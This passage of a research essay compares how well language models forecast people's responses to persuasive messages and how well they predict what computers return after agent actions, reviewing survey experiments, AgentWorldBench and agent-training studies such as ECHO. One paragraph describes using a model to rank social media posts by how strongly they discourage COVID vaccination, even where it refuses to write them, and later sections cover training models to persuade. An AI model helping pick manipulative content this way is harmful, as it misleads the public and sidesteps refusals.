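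Beam's attempts also include failures by design. The developers removed tasks the model nearly always solved and tasks it almost never solved, because training needs both good and bad attempts at the same task. In the invoice example, the six failures would be as much a part of the training as the seventh attempt. But reinforcement learning does not necessarily teach the model to predict what the computer will return.

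Human text still supplies much of the starting material, such as the bug, the question or the manual page, while the sandbox produces the results of the agent's actions. This works best where a program can run the task and check the result. A sandbox can reproduce a failing test far more easily than a supplier who stops answering emails, so the missing record of work in organisations is harder to generate.

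Some software projects have also begun to publish complete traces of their coding agents' sessions, so future pretraining text may contain far more step-by-step work than people ever wrote down. The claim that training text seldom records the results of actions applies most directly to pretraining on human-written text, and models of late 2026 also learn from much else. The claim is probably more accurate for older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

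## Do models predict people's reactions better than they predict the results of actions?

The main tests of these two abilities can't settle the question because their scores aren't comparable. In one, GPT-4 forecast fairly accurately which messages would change the average American's answers to a survey. In the other, newer models predicted much of what a computer returned after an agent's action. The first result is a correlation between averages, while the second is a score out of 100 for reproducing one particular output.

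The explanation from training text assumes that models know most about the effects that text records most densely. The evidence for this is mixed. For example, models predict the next screen of a desktop computer about as well as they predict terminal output, even though programmers often paste terminal output into forums and hardly anyone describes a desktop screen in writing.

### Which messages change people's answers?

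For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, some people might read an argument for a carbon tax while others read nothing, and then everyone says how strongly they support the tax. The researchers gave GPT-4 the message, the question and descriptions of imaginary respondents, and asked how these people would answer. They forecast the message's effect by comparing the average simulated answers with and without it.

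Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight line. For unpublished studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have read, the correlation was 0.90. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author, covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and for forecasts by open models.

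In the working paper, GPT-4 equalled or beat human forecasters, but in the final version, published in *Nature*, its accuracy was only similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining human and GPT-4 forecasts worked better than using either alone. Human forecasts therefore still contain some information about people's reactions that GPT-4's forecasts lack.

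These results are better evidence about persuasion than forum replies, because they include readers who would not have replied. GPT-4 apparently learned which messages persuade people, even though the text it learned from seldom shows who was persuaded. It may have learned this from ordinary arguments or from reports of earlier trials, and the correlation doesn't show which.

Forecasts like these can also be used directly to persuade people. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Someone could use a model this way to pick the most effective post from a large set, even if the model refused to write one.

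GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large an effect would be. Bickley reports that its estimates were around twice the real size. The correlation doesn't reflect this error, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. Suppose three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the errors are as large as if the model had forecast no effect for any message. Halving the forecasts would correct them, but only real experiments can show that two is the right divisor.

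Ferrara found a similar weakness with physical events in the domino test. If models misjudge size for both opinions and falling objects, the weakness can't come only from people failing to write down physical results.

### Harder forecasts

The 70 experiments cover many subjects, so a forecaster can do well partly by knowing that opinions on some subjects move more easily than on others. Someone trying to persuade people usually has a subject already and needs to know which message will work best. Megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments for the same outcome, come closer to testing whether a forecaster can predict that. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested model predictions against 15 megastudies with 606 effects and found lower correlations than in the 70 experiments, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

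Surveys also record what people say rather than what they do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers experiments that measure real-life behaviour. Accuracy was about 78% over 276 field experiments in economics, according to *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this work. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict.

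The same review describes a study in which Cui and colleagues tried to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects (the difference one factor makes overall) but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Tailoring a message relies on interactions, because a persuader who knows that statistics work slightly better than anecdotes on average still has to know whether they will work on a particular retired nurse who distrusts the government.

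### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

An average is far easier to predict than the individuals in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises support for a policy by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and that answers from people who read the same thing have a standard deviation of 25 points. If half the sample reads the message, the share of all variation in answers that the message accounts for is

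$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4^2}{25^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4^2} \approx 0.6\%$$

A forecaster who knew the effect exactly could predict the average shift in a large sample very well, but could tell almost nothing about how one particular person will answer. So even a correlation of 0.85 for averages doesn't show how well a model can predict the reactions of the person it is talking to.

Models have done much worse in direct tests on individuals. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* describes how 27 models predicted the reactions of 1,511 Serbian participants to posts. In the first study, the models chose among five options, from "like" to no reaction, and were right 70.7% of the time. However, if most people ignored most posts, a program that always guessed "no reaction" could also do well. The second study used only likes and dislikes,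 and the models scored 0.29 on a scale that corrects for lucky guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ordinary text classifiers, which work from the words in a post, scored 0.36. The study concludes that the models' success came from the content of the posts, not from any ability to simulate individuals. That seems plausible, although the comparison favours the classifiers, because only they had learned from examples of reactions.

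A digital twin is a model that uses information about a specific person to imitate them. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study which found that such twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate. But *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) cites work by Park and colleagues in which models used interviews with real people to answer survey questions on their behalf. The models matched people's answers almost as consistently as the people repeated their own. An interview may give a model far more information than a list of demographic facts does, at least about the kinds of question in a social survey.

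Simulating groups introduces its own distortions. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the Pew Research Center found artificial survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Madden cites several studies in which simulated answers varied too little. In one, the answers also clustered closer to the correct answer than real people's did. A model's prediction for the hundredth respondent can also depend on which others it simulated first. According to Bickley, GPT-4's forecasts of experimental results were more accurate for white and Republican samples.

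Most of this criticism is about replacing people with models, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise calls the practice unreliable. A model can portray a population badly and still rank messages correctly, as long as its errors are similar for every message. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) finds little consensus on what would prove that simulated people are valid, and describes researchers who check a model in one setting and then trust it in a related one.

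Dokyun Lee, whose talk Stafford summarises in *Predicting human behaviour*, objects that language models can recall results and fill in gaps between them but can't extrapolate to new situations. The check on unpublished studies largely rules out recall, since GPT-4 couldn't recall results that weren't in its training data. It doesn't rule out filling in gaps, because a new experiment on vaccine messages probably resembles dozens of old ones. Being able only to fill in gaps would be a serious limitation for a pollster asking about an unprecedented event. But it would support the explanation from training text, which predicts that models do best on situations that resemble many written records.

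### What will the computer return?

Wang, Todd and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether language models could simulate text-based worlds. AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team published with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026, covers seven kinds of environment. The team had five models carry out tasks from nine existing benchmarks on real systems, and recorded every action and response. The model under test reads the history up to some point, along with the next action, and predicts what the environment will return. The benchmark includes 2,170 such predictions.

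GPT-5.2 then compares each prediction with the real output and gives it five marks from 1 to 5. Suppose an agent asks for a list of the files in a folder:

- *Format*: does the prediction look like a file listing from that system?
- *Factuality*: does it name the right files?
- *Consistency*: has a file that the agent deleted earlier disappeared?
- *Realism*: does the system respond in the way the real one does?
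- *Quality*: is the listing complete, without padding?

The average of the five marks is converted to a score out of 100. GPT-5.2 checks for an exact match only where the model could have worked out the answer, such as the result of a calculation or the contents of a file it has already seen. GPT-5.2 accepts any plausible value for a random process number.

A Qwen model that the developers had trained specifically for this kind of prediction had the highest overall score, 58.7. GPT-5.4 scored less than half a point lower. Some of these points are for format and consistency rather than factual accuracy. When the developers compared three possible judges, the models scored highest on format and consistency and lowest on factuality with all three.

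The developers also wrote programs to check a narrower set of predictions whose right answers were clear enough for a rule to check. The programs test whether the model follows an instruction about how the environment should behave, predicts an error when one should occur, and keeps its predictions consistent with earlier changes. The table gives the best result by any model in each environment.

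| Environment | What the model predicts | Best score from the judge | Best score on program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search results and page contents | 37.8 | 77.6 |
| Websites | The next page in a browser | 54.7 | 81.6 |
| Terminal | The output of typed commands | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| Android phone | The next screen | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Software engineering | The results of reading, editing and running code | 68.5 | 62.4 |
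| Tool calls | Replies from services such as databases | 70.1 | 82.9 |
| Desktop computer | The next screen | 70.2 | 67.5 |

The judge scored all 16 models higher on desktops than on terminals. If prediction depended only on how much text records each one, terminals should be easier, because people post much more terminal output than desktop output. The result is more surprising because the developers chose harder moments from the desktop recordings and left out trivial ones such as typing into a box.

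In the program checks, which cover 15 models, nine models did better on desktops and six on terminals, though the best terminal score was about a point higher than the best desktop score. The desktop's lead therefore depends on the scoring method, but terminals don't have the clear advantage that a simple density account predicts under either method.

The two methods also disagree about the other environments. Desktops rank first by the judge's scores but second to last by the program checks, while search moves from last place to the middle. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, so an explanation based on density that fitted one column would not fit the other. Part of the reason is that the program checks cover different cases. The search cases, for example, include no errors and don't require the model to guess most of what a live search engine would return.

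Factors other than density probably affect these scores too. A domain can be easy to predict because it is repetitive. Most of a screen stays the same after a click, so a model can get much of the next screen right by copying the last one. A spreadsheet's print menu also looks the same on millions of computers, and help pages describe it. Other domains can be hard to predict because the answer depends on facts the model can't know, as with search results that change from day to day.

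GPT-5.4 could also have learned about desktops from the agent runs that developers now record, which may include far more desktop work than people ever wrote about. We therefore can't tell from its score what a model learns from human text alone. Skill in predicting one environment also carries over to others. When the Qwen team trained a model to predict only terminals, its score rose by 14.2 points for terminals and by 11.8 for search.

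The gap between two kinds of terminal check fits the density account better. GPT-5.4 passed 88.7% of the program checks on terminal errors but only 53.7% of those that required it to remember earlier changes in a terminal session. People paste error messages into forums but seldom post the long sessions that led to them. For tool calls, however, the same model did slightly better at remembering changes (88.0%) than at predicting errors (84.5%), so the gap may have more to do with terminals than with what people write down.

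### A fair test

The two results aren't comparable because they are scored differently. If predictions about people were scored as in AgentWorldBench, a model would have to predict what a particular forum user will write after reading a particular comment, and would lose marks for every wrong fact about the user's family. If predictions about computers were scored as in the survey experiments, a model would only have to predict an average effect, such as how much more often programs crash after an upgrade across hundreds of computers. The same models would then presumably look worse at predicting people and better at predicting computers.

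A fair test would give the same model two-way choices about both people's reactions and the results of actions. For reactions, the model would read two comments on the same ChangeMyView post, only one of which earned a delta for changing the poster's mind, and pick that one. For actions, researchers could run two different commands from the same starting point in a sandbox, show the model both outputs, and ask which command produced which. A model that ignored the comments or the commands would be right half the time on either task.

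A similar test already exists in neuroscience. Language models and human experts were shown two versions of a study's summary, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, the models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%, where guessing would score 50%. The studies were experiments on brains rather than on readers' reactions to messages, so models can evidently learn a good deal about the effects of actions when scientists write up the outcomes.

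Where researchers can't construct such pairs, they need to measure what the model would score without seeing the act. Suppose a model predicts people's reactions correctly 60% of the time without seeing the message and 80% with it, while for desktops it goes from 90% without seeing the click to 93% with it. (These numbers are invented.) The model is more accurate about desktops, but the message removes half of its errors about people and the click removes only 30% of its errors about desktops. In bits, the corresponding measure is

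$$G = 1 - \frac{L(\text{effect} \mid \text{context}, \text{act})}{L(\text{effect} \mid \text{context})}$$

where *L* is the average of $-\log_2 p$, and *p* is the probability the model gave to what really happened. *G* is 0 if knowing the act doesn't help and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. This also deals with the advantage that a model gets from copying an unchanged screen, because it can copy the screen just as well without seeing the click.

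Even then, the highest accuracy a model could reach would be lower for people than for computers. The same command from the same starting point nearly always gives the same output, but a person asked the same question twice may give different answers. Park and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their models' accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers. A fair test would need a similar adjustment, or it would penalise models for failing to predict answers that people couldn't reliably predict themselves.

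None of these tests compares people and computers in this way, and GPT-4, which produced the survey forecasts, isn't among the 16 models in AgentWorldBench. A fair comparison would also have to use pretrained models that developers haven't yet trained on agent runs or human ratings. To test whether density is the cause, it would have to include common and rare examples of both arguments and commands, such as a familiar argument about gun control and a rare one about fishing quotas, or a command that millions of people use and one that hardly anyone does. If a model predicted people's reactions better overall, but not when the arguments and commands were equally common in its training text, density would be a good explanation. If it still predicted people's reactions better, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps that people's reactions to different messages are more alike than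 the outputs of different commands.

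## Does training on the results of actions make models better agents?

Small models usually become somewhat better agents when developers train them to predict the results of actions. But the gains are uneven, and the same models also improve a great deal without getting better at prediction. Both findings are relevant to the claim that agents are held back because training text contains too few records of what actions do. If that claim is right, training on such records should help.

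Records of the results of actions are easy to supply, because every agent produces them as it works. When a model practises at a terminal, the computer's output becomes part of the text the model reads, but most training methods don't train the model to predict that output. Several research teams have now trained models with between 1.5 and 35 billion parameters to predict it. Because they did this after pretraining, their experiments can show whether records of results help an agent, but not whether a lack of them in pretraining text caused the gap between models' abilities at persuasion and at autonomous work.

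### How ECHO works

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, a study from Microsoft Research, started from a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). A round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts at a task, such as repairing a broken script. In each attempt it can take up to 16 turns, and it reads the computer's reply after every command.
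2. A program tests the result. An attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
3. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average of the 16. It makes the action tokens, meaning the reasoning and commands that the model wrote, more probable if the attempt beat the average and less probable if it fell short.

If all 16 attempts fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that round. This wastes a lot of training when the model is weak. In the experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. But even a failed attempt records what each command did.

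ECHO adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{Env}}, \qquad L_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$L_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the reward-based loss on action tokens. $L_{\text{Env}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, applied to the computer's replies to the model's own commands. Here $x_t$ is a token that the terminal returned, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the command, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the replies. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts relative to reward, and Shrivastava and colleagues chose 0.05. $L_{\text{Env}}$ doesn't measure whether a command was a good idea, so the model can learn as much about predicting replies from deleting the wrong folder as from deleting the right one.

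The weight on the prediction term has to be small. Below 0.01, the term had little reliable effect. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the agent produced useless, predictable output. An agent can always make its predictions more accurate by taking actions whose results are easy to predict, so prediction can't replace reward as the goal.

The table shows success rates on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of 89 harder tasks. In the middle three rows, the 8-billion-parameter model had first learned to imitate about 15,000 demonstrations by GLM-4.6, a stronger model.

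| Starting model | Further training | Held-out tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 34.2% | 1.57% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward only | 54.9% | 2.70% |
| Qwen3-8B | ECHO | 63.7% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | None | 38.5% | 5.62% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | Reward only | 63.5% | 7.64% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | ECHO | 73.1% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 35.3% | 4.27% |
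| Qwen3-14B | Reward only | 60.3% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | ECHO | 65.0% | 10.79% |

ECHO roughly doubled success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared with training on reward alone, but the starting rates were very low, and the larger model still failed 89% of the time with ECHO. Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks five times. The smaller model went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23, and the larger one from 23 to 48. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 percentage points, so the smaller model's gain of 2.5 points is only a little more than one standard error of the difference. The larger model's gain of 5.6 points is much harder to attribute to luck.

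Part of the smaller model's gain may come from working faster, since the share of its attempts that ran out of time fell from 19.8% to 9.0%. That can't explain the larger model's gain, because its timeouts rose slightly.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harder benchmark, demonstrations helped more than ECHO did. They raised the score after reward training from 2.70% to 7.64%, and ECHO without demonstrations produced half of that gain. On the 100 held-out tasks, it produced as large a gain as demonstrations did. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which commands to try first, how to divide up a task and when to stop. When the model had already seen the demonstrations, ECHO added one success across 445 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it added almost ten points on the held-out tasks.

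### Agents improved without predicting better

To check that ECHO had taught the models to predict terminal output, Shrivastava and colleagues tested them on the output from 2,168 attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On the held-out tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 75% to 93%. On one set of less familiar tasks, that probability rose from about 63% to 73%. Reward training alone hardly changed the loss on any of the sets.

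Yet reward alone had raised success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, and ECHO added a further 8.8 points. So about 70% of the total improvement came without noticeably better prediction of terminal output. This counts against the explanation from training text, because an agent can improve greatly while getting hardly any better at predicting what its commands will do.

A likely reason is that an agent at a terminal seldom needs to predict a result, because it can run the command and look. It can succeed more often by checking its work or trying something else after an error. Prediction should matter more when a mistake is serious or the result comes slowly, as when an agent deletes a customer's records or emails a supplier. None of these experiments tests that kind of work.

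The results differ on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harder benchmark. Reward alone added about one point for each of the two models without demonstrations, and the prediction term added another 2.5 and 5.6 points. Learning what commands do may therefore matter more on unfamiliar tasks, where habits picked up in training are less useful. These results are based on a few dozen successes, though.

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model without reward, for up to 100 more steps of predicting the computer's replies to the model's own commands. Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 on another set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third. For all three sets, they had removed attempts with malformed commands from the training data. They report the best change for each set, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than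 they are.

They suspect that prediction helps when the output shows the agent what to do next. A Python error, for example, usually shows which line failed. Tasks in the third set depended more on settings and running programs that the terminal didn't display, so a model could learn to predict the output without learning much about them.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

The Qwen team, whose specialised model had the highest overall score on AgentWorldBench, tested prediction as a separate stage of training. Many replies in the traces it collected for *Qwen-AgentWorld* carried little information, and some just repeated the agent's request. The team compared the words in each action with the words in the reply, and used only about 5% of the tokens from replies that mostly repeated the action. It also removed steps on which the screen hadn't changed, because these teach a model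 to copy the last screen whatever the agent does. Counting all the tokens that computers return would therefore overstate how much a trace records about consequences, just as counting repeated wording would overstate how informative forum replies are.

For the warm-up experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model on prediction alone. The model read a trace up to an action, reasoned about it and predicted the reply. Another model scored the prediction against the real reply, and programs checked some of the answers. The trained model never issued a command during this process. The team then tested it on real tasks without further training.

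| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (using software tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last three benchmarks cover kinds of work that the prediction training didn't include. These starting points are also much higher than ECHO's, so the gains can't all come from teaching a very weak agent the basics.

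The model also predicted better while it worked. When its reasoning predicted what would happen next on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it was correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before training. The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because each version decided when to make a prediction. In one task, the model had to get a mail server to accept messages for a mailing list, but the server rejected the address as unknown. The untrained version predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it kept adjusting routes until time ran out. The trained version predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, and the tests passed.

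The main weakness of this experiment is that the reported results compare the model only with itself before the warm-up, not with a copy that had equal training on something else. The team points out that predicting a computer's reply requires careful reasoning about a long document. Practice at such reasoning might help an agent whatever the document is about. A better control would be a copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning on a different task, such as answering difficult questions about long legal contracts.

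Another result in the same work makes the missing control more important. The warm-up started from an internal version of the model and brought it to about the level of the released version, which scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench. The released version had not been trained to predict environments either, so the warm-up may have taught skills that other kinds of training also teach.

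The team also trained agents on results predicted by its specialised model instead of real ones. A search agent that practised with a simulated search engine on an invented internet improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, while one that practised with a real search engine reached 45.6. The simulated search engine had instructions to withhold full answers, so the agent had to open pages and read them. For agents that use software tools, simulation without such instructions brought little or no gain. How much an agent learns from results seems to depend both on how many it sees and on whether they force it to do something useful.

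### Program traces in mid-training

Meta introduced records of results earlier in training. Its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model learned from them during mid-training (FAIR CodeGen team, 2025, *CWM*). The team argues that a programmer has to know what code does when it runs, while ordinary training text mostly shows what code looks like.

Its largest set of records came from running more than 120 million Python functions and saving the values of their variables after each line. For example, if `total` is 12, `price` is 3, and the next line adds the price to the total, the record contains the values before the line, the line itself, and the new total of 15. Each step is a complete consequence record with a context, an act and an effect, although the act is a line of code rather than an agent's decision.

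The team also produced three million traces of agents repairing software. In just under half of them, the team had introduced the bug on purpose, for example by swapping two variables. The team kept failed attempts because a failure shows how a computer behaves just as well as a success does. The model learned to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's replies. Because the replies were repetitive, the team skipped a random half of them.

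Code World Model correctly predicted the output of 94.3% of the short programs in one test. It also solved 65.8% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified when it could generate several solutions and submit the best-ranked one. The first result shows that a model can learn to predict program behaviour very well from suitable records. The second is harder to interpret because the model also had extensive reinforcement learning and learned to imitate other models' choices from their agent traces. The *daVinci-Dev* runs have the same problem. The Code World Model team says its evidence that predicting results improves coding is early.

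### Do the results have to match the actions?

If records help because they show what actions do, then attaching the wrong result to each action should remove the benefit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, using ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Like ECHO, their method trains an agent on reward and prediction together. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

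| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and correct results | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Reward and shuffled results | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Reward and random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| Reward and correct results, with the standard prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Shuffling the results removed most of the gain, so the model learned from the match between actions and results. This is better evidence for the value of consequence records than either ECHO or the Qwen warm-up. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. One 3-billion-parameter model from Meta gained much more, going from 4.0% to 62.2% on WebShop. With reward alone, that model succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from.

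In the last row of the table, adding the standard prediction loss made the agent worse than training on reward alone. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, the standard loss pushes that token's score up with a force of $1-p$. For a random order number with *p* = 0.01, the force is 0.99, close to the maximum, even though the model cannot learn to predict the number. Lu and colleagues used a loss whose force is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 here. Their loss also ignores tokens that the model already predicts reasonably well. ECHO used the standard loss and still improved its agents, perhaps because it gave prediction a weight of only 0.05, whereas the weight in Lu and colleagues' method can be as high as 1.

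Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained models on results at a different stage, when they imitate demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, a more capable model. Some learned to predict only the demonstrator's actions, while others also learned to predict the computer's replies, which made up about 45% of the tokens. All then received the same reward training. The table shows how many Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks they solved in a single attempt and how many at least once in 16 attempts.

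| Model | Learned to predict during imitation | Single attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions and results | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions and results | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Predicting results helped the smaller model on both measures. The larger one became less reliable on a single attempt but solved a wider range of tasks over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that the model kept more variety in its commands, for example in the options and file names it tried. Variety is useful if a program can pick out the attempt that worked. If nobody can easily check the attempts, the model has to succeed on a single one, so the larger model became slightly worse at working alone.

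Their controls are less encouraging than Lu and colleagues'. Before reward training, the larger model solved 7.9% of tasks in a single attempt, whether the replies it had learned to predict were the real results of the actions or came from unrelated computer logs. With shuffled replies from other traces, it solved only 3.7%, perhaps because these looked plausible and taught it false connections. A model that learned to predict only the results, and no actions, solved nothing. Predicting results helped only after reward training, and they report no reward-trained model that had first learned from the unrelated logs, so those logs might have worked as well.

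Zhang and colleagues also retested ECHO on models that had learned from demonstrations. Compared with reward alone, ECHO raised the smaller model's single-attempt score from 5.6% to 5.9% and lowered the larger one's from 12.3% to 9.6%. This isn't an exact replication, because they trained for 135 steps and Shrivastava and colleagues trained for 500. But the results agree with the original finding that ECHO added almost nothing on this benchmark once a model had seen demonstrations. Developers of commercial agents surely use plenty of demonstrations, so they probably shouldn't expect ECHO to double their success rates.

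### Watching someone else and trying it yourself

Most text about actions describes what other people did, often people who knew more than the reader does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple puzzle to show why such records can mislead a learner. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of the expert that leave out what the expert knew.

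The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. As a prediction about the expert, this is perfect. But if the model has to choose a box itself, it will pick one at random and then predict a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, because the expert's choices always were. If *a* is the chosen box and θ is the box that holds the prize, then

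$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*do(a)* means that somebody chose *a* without knowing θ, so the choice gives no information about θ. A million more records of the expert wouldn't correct the error, because none of them would contain a frog. The model's own attempts would contain a frog about half the time, so training on their results would correct the error quickly.

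Software records can have the same flaw. In *daVinci-Dev*'s rebuilt traces, the agent never opens a wrong file, so a model that imitates them might open a file more or less at random and then proceed as if the bug were in it.

The problem disappears if the learner can see what the expert saw. Imitation would work if each record began with a note giving the prize's location and the model got the same note. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations often contain enough detail to provide this information indirectly. For a programmer, a detailed bug report that names the faulty file would provide it.

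Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, are more hopeful. They argue that a learner that has only watched others can still acquire a strategy for finding out what causes what, and use it once it can act. Suppose the records show someone who doesn't know where the prize is, opens a box, finds a frog and then opens the other box. A model that imitates this person will search correctly without knowing in advance what is in the boxes, because the person's choices didn't depend on hidden knowledge either.

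Explanations in the data made such strategies easier to learn, which is encouraging for training on text, since people often explain why they tried something. But Lampinen and colleagues note that active learning can be much more effective than watching for people, animals and artificial agents, and they expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

The two arguments are compatible. A learner draws the wrong lessons from records of people's actions when those people knew something it doesn't, and learns well from them when those people were also trying to find something out. Public text about computers contains both kinds of record. A tutorial or a commit usually shows the work of someone who already has the answer, while a help thread shows people still looking for it.

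In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared practice with written records for data analysis. A program ran random sequences of database operations and kept only the final output. An agent then had to explore the database and find operations that produced the same output. To stop it from simply printing the answer, the researchers ran its solution on altered copies of the database that it couldn't see. After this practice and some ordinary training on each of six benchmarks, models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 9.6 and 9.3 points higher on average than models with only the ordinary training.

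Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the practice with next-token prediction on 34,267 short documents, each of which described a table, gave an expression for analysing it and stated the result. Training on these written records of consequences lowered scores by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. The documents totalled only 6.6 million tokens, came from a template and showed single steps without any exploration, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model could learn from trillions of tokens of varied text. It does show that training a finished model on written results can make it worse.

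Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts at the practice tasks was even worse, lowering scores by 5.7 and 4.7 points. So the results can't depend only on whose actions a record shows. Training only on successes leaves out the failures, and imitation doesn't let the model try something and find out whether it works.

To test what the agents had learned from practice, Liu and colleagues built a puzzle in which a sales table could be in any of 64 versions (six bits of uncertainty). The versions recorded the same facts with different codes, such as "MLB" or "Mrlbr" for the town of Marlborough, and the agent could tell them apart only by running queries. After each query, the researchers counted how many versions were still possible. Agents that had practised eliminated more uncertainty than those trained on documents or successful attempts. They had learned to choose informative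 actions, the kind of strategy that Lampinen and colleagues describe.

Other agents' records may be adequate for learning what a computer will do, as opposed to learning what to do next. The Qwen warm-up improved performance even though it used recorded traces of other agents. In a more direct comparison, drawn from Zhang and colleagues' results, models that learned to predict the results of a demonstrator's actions during imitation scored higher on a single attempt at Terminal-Bench 2.0 than models that learned to predict the results of their own actions with ECHO. The smaller model scored 7.2% against 5.9%, and the larger one scored 11.0% against 9.6%. The comparison is uneven, because imitation training gave the demonstrator's results as much weight as actions, while ECHO gave the models' own results a weight of only 0.05.

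## Does training on persuasion outcomes make models more persuasive?

Training on measured changes of opinion has made open models clearly more persuasive, but it has added little to chatbots already trained by large companies. These experiments are similar to the ones on agents. If pretraining text already had plenty of evidence of who changed their mind and why, training on extra records of changed minds should help only slightly, and pretraining on more text should help a lot. Neither prediction can be tested cleanly, because a larger pretraining run also adds more facts and better prose, and extra records may only bring out something the model had already learned.

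### 91,000 conversations about politics

By far the largest experiment on the subject comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Their three studies had 76,977 participants in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. (Many people took part more than once, so these were 42,357 different people.)

Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100. One position was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more. Participants then had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The studies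 covered 707 positions, and nearly everyone gave a final rating. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

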